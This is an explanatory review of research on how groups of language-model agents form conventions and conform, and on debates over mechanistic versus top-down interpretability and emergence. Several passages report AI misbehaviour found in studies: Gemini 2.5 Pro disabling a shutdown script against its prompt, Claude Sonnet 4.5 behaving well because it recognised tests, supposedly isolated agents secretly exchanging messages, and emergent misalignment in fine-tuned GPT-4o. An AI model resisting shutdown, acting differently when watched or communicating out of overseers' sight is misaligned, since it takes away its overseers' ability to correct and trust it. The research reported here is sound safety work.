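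The bias came from how agents responded to their histories. Suppose a Llama 3.1 agent plays Q while its partner plays M, then switches to M while its partner plays Q. It next plays M again 55% of the time. With the letters swapped, it plays Q again only 15% of the time. An agent that treated the letters alike would repeat its last letter equally often in both cases. By the third interaction, agents chose M 56% of the time overall, and each choice of M made later agents more likely to choose it too.

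In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models may only be repeating material about such games from their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most identified the game as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best move. In *Reply to “Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage”*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the models they tested treated the game as one against a single partner. If every pair kept the letter it first matched on, different pairs would keep different letters and the group would never agree.

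The objection weakens the claim that the agents invented conventions without any relevant knowledge. But knowing the game doesn't give an agent a reason to prefer Q or M, so it doesn't easily explain the collective bias. The objection also matters little for predicting a group's behavior, because an agent's responses have the same consequences whether it learned them from game theory papers or elsewhere.

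### Predicting a group from one copy

Flint Ashery and colleagues concluded that the bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents. This is true if we test only agents with an empty history. But all the agents have the same weights, so someone could give one copy each possible history in turn and record its responses. With two words and a memory of five interactions, there are only 1,365 histories.

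Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, did this for four models. They then simulated groups by looking up the recorded probabilities, without running the models again, and the results closely matched those of real groups. Across 11 pairs of words, they found that interaction could strengthen an individual preference, create one or reverse it. When choosing between "her" and "his", individual agents from all four models had nearly identical tendencies, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his".

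The outcome also depended on group size. Chance matters more in a small group, because a word that gets ahead early can quickly fill most agents' memories. In a large group, early fluctuations average out, and every run that reaches agreement ends with the same word. The group size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Testing a small group would therefore not have been enough to predict a larger one.

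De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found that a simpler description works when each agent can see what all the others think. They gave agents from nine models 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from immigration policy to cats and dogs. One random agent at a time received a list of the others' opinions and stated its own. The agents kept no memory. For almost every model and pair of opinions, the probability of choosing opinion A followed one curve:

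P = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the share of the group that supports A minus the share that supports B, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's own preference. For β = 2, the curve gives these values:

| Share of the group that supports A | Chance of choosing A, weak preference (h = 0.1) | Chance of choosing A, stronger preference (h = 0.3) |
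|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 12% |
| 30% | 23% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 77% |
| 70% | 88% | 94% |

With the weak preference, an agent in an evenly split group chooses A 60% of the time, and the group usually moves towards A. But if support for A starts below 40%, each new choice tends to lower it further, until it reaches about 3.5%. With the stronger preference, support for A rises from any starting point. When β is 2, this happens if h is above 0.27.

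De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned if it is stuck with the opinion its members would not have reached from an even split. By this definition, a group that settles on dogs can be misaligned, so the word sounds more alarming than it should. But the same could happen with opinions that matter. This misalignment was possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs in Gemma 3 27B and about 30% in GPT-5 mini.

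A temporary influence can therefore have a lasting effect. In one test, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them. The group kept its new opinion, even though no agent in it had any memory of the event. On renewable energy, where Gemma's preference was stronger, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The researchers also used the curve to calculate how many stubborn agents were needed to tip a group, and the predictions were close to the observed numbers.

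### Information that no single agent carries

Some tasks require agents to do different things, so it is useful to measure whether they are coordinating or merely behaving alike. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested this with groups of ten agents. Each agent guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so some have to adjust more than others.

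Riedl's measure is based on mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose two agents each guess high or low at random, and the next result depends only on whether their guesses match. This is synergy, because neither guess alone gives any information about the result, but the two together give one bit. If the agents instead always make the same guess and that guess determines the result, there is redundancy, because either guess gives the full bit and the other adds nothing.

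One of Riedl's tests takes the information that the group's current error gives about its next error, and subtracts the information that each agent's guess gives separately:

S = I(group now; group next) − [ I(agent 1 now; group next) + I(agent 2 now; group next) + … ]

A positive score means the whole predicts its own future better than the parts do with their separate contributions added together. Redundancy lowers the score because information shared by several parts is subtracted more than once. Another test checks for synergy in pairs of agents. To rule out coincidence, Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data, in which the agents' identities or the timing of their guesses no longer lined up.

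He ran 200 GPT-4.1 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a persona with a job and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might do. Average scores were above zero in all three conditions, but only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant on the test above, fewer than the 5% we would expect by chance. The result is convincing only when all the groups are combined.

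The third condition produced the clearest differences between agents and the most predictable groups, but its success rate did not differ significantly from those of the other conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, though groups with more of both did better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends tests of this kind before anyone claims that a group is more than the sum of its parts.

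We may still be able to predict a group from its members when it has synergy in this sense. In the example with two guesses, anyone who knows the rule and both guesses can work out the result. The measure shows only that neither guess is enough on its own. The same was true of the neurons for pointed objects and socks.

### What laboratory games leave out

Studying one copy was enough to predict these groups because the games gave it few possible inputs. With ten letters instead of two, a memory of five interactions allows about ten billion histories. Agents that write freely to one another have far too many possible histories to test, and nobody has shown that a two-parameter curve would describe their behavior.

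The games also used identical agents, which met at random or saw everyone's opinion. Flint Ashery and colleagues say future work should include realistic social networks and mixtures of different models. In a mixed group, one copy's responses would no longer be enough to understand the group. In a network, a few well-connected agents might have a disproportionate influence.

In all of these games, the researchers decided in advance how agents could influence one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. The report found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages during an evaluation. A prediction that treated these agents as separate would have been wrong, even if it described each agent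 accurately.

The models' weights also stayed fixed in the games. If developers train a later model on text that a group of agents wrote, a convention that existed only in the agents' contexts could become part of the new model's weights. Predicting the result would require knowing both how the group behaves and how training on its text generalises, and the studies so far have examined these separately.

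## The proposal to study networks from the top down

De Marzo and colleagues needed only a two-number curve to predict how groups of agents would settle on an opinion, and did not look at a single neuron. Some researchers think we should study individual models in a similar way, starting from large-scale patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue for this in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), which advises the field to spend less on mechanistic interpretability and to plan on the assumption that it will fail. Their argument rests on four claims:

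- AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through many weak, nonlinear connections.
- Scientists understand complex systems by studying large-scale patterns. Meteorologists don't track molecules of air, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.
- No explanation short enough for a person to grasp can capture a model whose weights fill terabytes. It will omit rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.
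- More than a decade of interpretability research has produced almost nothing of lasting use.

They propose that researchers start instead from representations, which are patterns of activity across many neurons.

### Whether a network is a complex system

People use "complex system" loosely, so it helps to have a definition. Ladyman and Wiesner, who looked for what complex systems have in common across the sciences, list four conditions. A network in training seems to meet all of them:

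| Condition | In a network during training |
|---|---|
| Many parts and interactions | Billions of weights connect the neurons of a large model |
| Disorder, in the sense that nothing coordinates the parts | The correction to each weight ignores how the other weights are about to change |
| Feedback, so that past interactions affect later ones | The signals that pass through a connection change its weight |
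| Openness to the outside | New examples and error signals keep arriving |

A complex system must also show at least one typical product of these conditions, such as robustness to the loss of some parts or stable structure that forms without a plan. Induction heads are an example of such structure.

The claim that AI models are complex systems is reasonable for networks in training. But interpretability researchers mostly study trained networks, which fit the definition less well. Their weights no longer change, and within a single pass signals travel only from input to output. There is some feedback when a language model writes text, because each token becomes part of its next input.

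A network that meets the conditions may still be explainable. Apart from its modest size, the modular addition network met them during training, and Nanda and colleagues worked out its procedure.

The condition about disorder needs the most care, because training is decentralised only in a limited sense. When a beehive gets hot, each bee reacts to the heat it feels, and together the bees cool the hive without any of them directing the others. Training is similar only in that the program calculates each weight's correction as if the other weights stayed fixed, and nothing checks whether the corrections fit together. But a bee only has to sense the temperature around it, whereas a hidden neuron's error signal depends on the weights of all the later layers, and one program computes every such signal from a single loss.

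Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that individual components reveal little, because models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove whole layers. But this robustness has exceptions, since removing one weight ruined Llama-7B. Individual components can also explain the robustness, as Wang and colleagues showed when they found backup heads in GPT-2 small.

### Whether to start from the large scale

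Meteorologists can work with averages such as pressure and temperature and ignore individual molecules. They can do this because the molecules of a gas are nearly interchangeable, so replacing a molecule's many collisions with their average effect loses little accuracy. The neurons of a trained network are not interchangeable, because training sets each one's weights separately. A layer's average activation would therefore be almost useless for telling whether the model is adding numbers or naming a capital city.

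The comparison with psychology has a different weakness. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, but drivers can't inspect their own neurons. Psychologists study behaviour partly because they have never been able to record every neuron in a person's brain. Researchers can read and change everything in a neural network, although the chip experiment shows that this access is not enough to understand it.

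A stronger argument for starting from the large scale is that the large scale can influence the parts, which philosophers call downward causation. If someone drives a small box of loosely packed balls ten miles in a truck, the obvious explanation for where a particular ball ends up is that someone moved the box. A list of all the collisions between the balls would be extremely long and would leave out the truck.

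This example doesn't show that the large scale has causal powers of its own. The truck and the box also consist of particles, and the walls of the box push the balls one collision at a time. An account of all those particles would predict where the ball ends up. The truck is still the better explanation, because it would explain where the ball ends up just as well if the balls had collided differently.

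In this weaker sense, downward explanations are common in neural networks. We can calculate the activation of any neuron in the modular addition network from the weights and the input. But to explain why most of its neurons respond to waves of a single frequency, we have to mention that the task is cyclic and that weight decay favoured rotation over memorisation. Neither fact is in the finished weights, so reading them can show how the network adds but not why training produced that method.

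### Short explanations and rare cases

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could shrink terabytes of weights a billionfold, to a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If that were possible, they argue, engineers could probably build a far smaller model to do the same job. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. Lillicrap and Kording's point about facts leads to the same conclusion. The modular addition network also fits the argument, since a short formula explains it and a short program could replace it.

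But an explanation of a large model can be longer than a paragraph. Describing each neuron in GPT-2 XL in 50 words would take about 15 million words, which is too much to remember but could still be searched. Researchers can also explain one behaviour at a time. The evidence on this approach gives Hendrycks and Hiscott some support, since the last few percent of a circuit's faithfulness can require most of its connections.

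The same worry applies to their own proposal, representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. Researchers look for the pattern of activity that goes with a trait such as honesty, then monitor, strengthen or weaken it. If the pattern is a single direction, it is a much shorter description than a circuit and presumably misses more exceptions. In Li and colleagues' study, for example, removing a misalignment direction taken from the wrong kind of data made a model more misaligned.

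The essay's evidence about past research is uneven. It includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that seem to matter most to a classifier. Some of these maps hardly changed when researchers set the classifier's layers to random values. That is a serious failure, but the maps were never meant to identify neurons or circuits. Two other cases are more relevant:

- **BERT.** In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in this early language model. With a different set of texts, the pattern vanished.
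- **Chinchilla.** In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months tracing how this model of 70 billion weights did one task. The parts they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

These cases show the same problem as the circuits that changed with the wording of the prompts. They are good reasons to test an explanation on new inputs, but they don't show that every explanation will fail. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent", which was too harsh even then. Lindsey and colleagues had already made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento" by changing features for Texas and California, and Goodfire's audits have since made single neurons look more informative. However, these are mostly gains in understanding, and Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly want methods that make models safer.

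### What a high-level description has to do

Krakauer and colleagues also favour high-level descriptions, but they are stricter about what counts as one. A good high-level description "screens off" the details, meaning that once we know the high-level variables, knowing the weights and activations too would not help us predict what we want to know. Calling a model "honest" is not enough unless we can use that label to predict what the model will do.

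In our small networks, a description can pass this test for one question but fail it for another. Networks A and C give the same output on every input, so we can predict their outputs from the function they share. But the same training on one input changed their outputs on another input by different amounts, so we also need the weights to predict the effects of training.

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of emergence. They call a fluid a "knowledge-out" system, because its simple, nearly identical molecules produce complicated flow. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, because training adjusts each part to fit structure that already exists in human text. Impressive behaviour is weak evidence of emergence in such a system, since training may have programmed it in, just as engineers build arithmetic into a calculator. Anyone who claims emergence in a language model therefore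 has to find a simpler organisation inside it.

They name five signs to look for, and a system should show at least some of them:

- a new organisation that appears as the system grows
- an abrupt change in that organisation
- compressed internal representations that the system uses
- new basic units for encoding regularities
- success on tasks unlike those the system learned from

One candidate is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers reported that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which was not part of its training data. If the model uses this representation, a person could predict which moves it will treat as legal from the board instead of the weights. But another study concluded that the supposed representation was closer to a large "bag of heuristics". Krakauer and colleagues also see only weak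 evidence that the representation causes the model's predictions, so they don't count OthelloGPT as a certain case.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers often use "emergent" in a different sense. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted it. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

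In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that some of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p<sup>10</sup>.

| Accuracy per token, p | Accuracy on the whole answer, p<sup>10</sup> |
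|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The model still seems to fail at the task as its accuracy per token rises steadily from 50% to 80%. It then seems to learn almost all of the task as that accuracy rises from 80% to 99%.

We can apply the same reasoning to the addition results if we pretend that every answer has four digits, each equally hard. The scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to 32%, 53% and 95% per digit. The score for whole answers rises at a rate of 21 points per tenfold increase in size between the first two models, and 64 points between the last two. The score per digit rises at a rate of 64 points and then 37. The choice of measure therefore affects whether progress appears to speed up or slow down, though this is a simplified calculation from only three models.

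The reply doesn't explain every possible jump, because it assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. A model might instead either be able to carry digits, and get every token right, or be unable to, and get the answer wrong. The score for whole answers would then jump only if the model gained this ability suddenly. Even if accuracy per token improves smoothly, forecasts may be poor. Someone who predicts 90% accuracy per token when the true value turns out to be 95% will expect a score of 35% on ten-token answers instead of 60%, a difference that matters to a user who needs the whole answer.

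The dispute was still open when Krakauer and colleagues reviewed it in September 2025. Smoother measures had removed some of the jumps, but other studies questioned whether this holds in general. Another proposal was that large models simply get better at using examples in the prompt and following instructions, and that this improvement is predictable.

Induction heads show that a sudden change doesn't have to come from the scoring. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the loss also dropped suddenly, although it is a smooth measure. This happened while one network was training, not between networks of different sizes. But it happened because several parts were useful only together, and the same could happen as models grow.

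Krakauer and colleagues argue that neither side's evidence would settle whether an ability is emergent in the stricter sense. A program may start to work only when its last piece is in place, so its score can jump without any new organisation. A smooth improvement could also hide a real reorganisation. They find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive because Guth and Ménard looked inside the network. They studied networks whose test error falls, rises and falls again as the networks grow, and found that the peak of the rise coincided with a qualitative change in the statistics of the weights.

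### Explaining the training instead of the network

Lillicrap and Kording propose explaining a network by its data, its objective and its learning rule. Looking at these is often the quickest way to predict what a network will be good at, and specifying them is the only practical way to build one. But they are a poor guide to which of several possible networks training will produce. Using the same recipe, Zhong and colleagues got some networks that added with the "Clock" algorithm, some that used the "Pizza" algorithm, and many that used neither. Betley and colleagues knew exactly what data they had used to fine-tune GPT-4o, but its answers about ruling the world still surprised them.

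*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes making this kind of explanation quantitative through a "learning mechanics" that would predict average quantities during and after training, without following every weight. Cohen and colleagues' central flow is one of its successes, and scaling laws are another. Within one family of architectures, a model's final loss falls as a power of its size, the amount of data and the computation used. If ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 0.8, a hundred times as much multiplies it by 0.64. Engineers can fit such a curve to small models and use it to forecast the loss of a much larger one, but nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponent from the data and the architecture.

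The theory also helps engineers choose settings. In plain gradient descent on small batches, doubling both the step size and the batch size while halving the number of steps leaves the path of training nearly unchanged. Another result shows how to adjust the settings as a network gets wider, so engineers can find a good step size on a narrow model, which takes less compute to train, and use it on a wide one.

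But we can't tell from the average loss what a particular model has learned. If the loss falls by 0.01, the model may have become slightly better at predicting every token, or its loss may have fallen by 1 on one token in a hundred, which means it gives the right token about 2.7 times as much probability in those cases. Both changes fit the same scaling law, though the second is more likely to involve a new ability, so the loss can be predictable even when abilities are not. For the same reason, we can't use a law that holds for every large network to tell which networks will deceive their users.

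*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* accepts limits of this kind and says that a useful theory must leave out detail. It also reports that image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and that the representations inside vision and language models become more alike as the models improve. If networks do converge in this way, a description of one would partly describe the rest. However, how much convergence researchers find depends heavily on how they measure similarity.

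### Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach

In late 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons: sparse autoencoders still left large errors, models compensated for ablations, and modern agents behave in ways that depend on long texts, random choices and outside tools. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, wrote that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". The team was less pessimistic, writing that the ambitious goals might still be reached with enough time and investment.

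In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued that researchers should tie their work to a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a real safety problem. His team tries the simplest methods first, including methods that don't require examining the model's internals.

In the main example, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, and the rate unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model was behaving well because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had calculated the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

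This worked without anyone having to understand how the model recognises tests. But the 8% is hard to interpret, because several other directions also stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, yet did not bring out the same bad behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that the main difficulty is confirming that the behaviour changed because the awareness was gone, and not as a side effect. To check that, researchers need to know more about what each direction does.

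The team's own study of Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't examine activations. While solving maths problems, the model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. They then stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model always complied. They had correctly predicted the effect of this change, which is a good test of an explanation. But the test doesn't show what Gemini would do in an untested situation, or when its written reasoning leaves out the real cause.

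Another project found a high-level description of the kind Krakauer and colleagues ask for. The researchers compared, token by token, a base model with a version trained to reason. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as when the reasoning model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. When the base model was made to continue from "Wait", it reconsidered fairly well. This suggested that the base model could already reconsider and lacked only the ability to tell when to do so. The researchers then had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, so a simple description based on timing accounted for much of what training had added.

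Some researchers object to the whole approach. One reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton could not have predicted the uses of mechanics before he invented it. Others answered that most progress comes from smaller steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that methods will survive because they beat simple alternatives on some metric, whether or not they help anyone understand a model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* partly avoids this problem by counting a successful prediction from an explanation as a proxy task. But a method that explains models well but has no immediate use would still struggle to get support.

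### Why each level needs the others

Hendrycks and Hiscott say that inspecting the details of a complex system can be unnecessary or even misleading. Jonas and Kording's chip study supports the claim that it can mislead, since their measurements were misleading without a good idea of what the chip computes. But Krakauer and colleagues' standard gives high-level researchers a reason to look at the parts. If a system learned from human text, its behaviour alone can't show whether a simpler organisation has formed inside, so researchers have to examine its weights and activations.

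It is also unclear which level is the bottom. Hendrycks and Hiscott put neurons and circuits there, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* puts them in the middle, as the biology of networks, with the physics of training below them and the psychology of a model's goals and personality above. The paper predicts that research on the physics and research on the biology will help each other. Interpretability researchers often assume that features are directions in the space of activations, or that a circuit occupies a particular part of the network. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. Interpretability, in turn, gives theorists specific phenomena to explain, such as induction heads and the waves in the modular addition network.

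Singh and colleagues' experiment on induction heads already combined the two approaches. They had to know the three parts of the circuit before they could clamp any of them, and they needed a theory of how the parts learn together to explain why progress looked sudden.

Wang and colleagues studied emergent misalignment from the top down, starting with the behaviour of whole models and searching for features that could produce it. They found a toxic persona feature that could warn of misalignment even when the misalignment test detected none.
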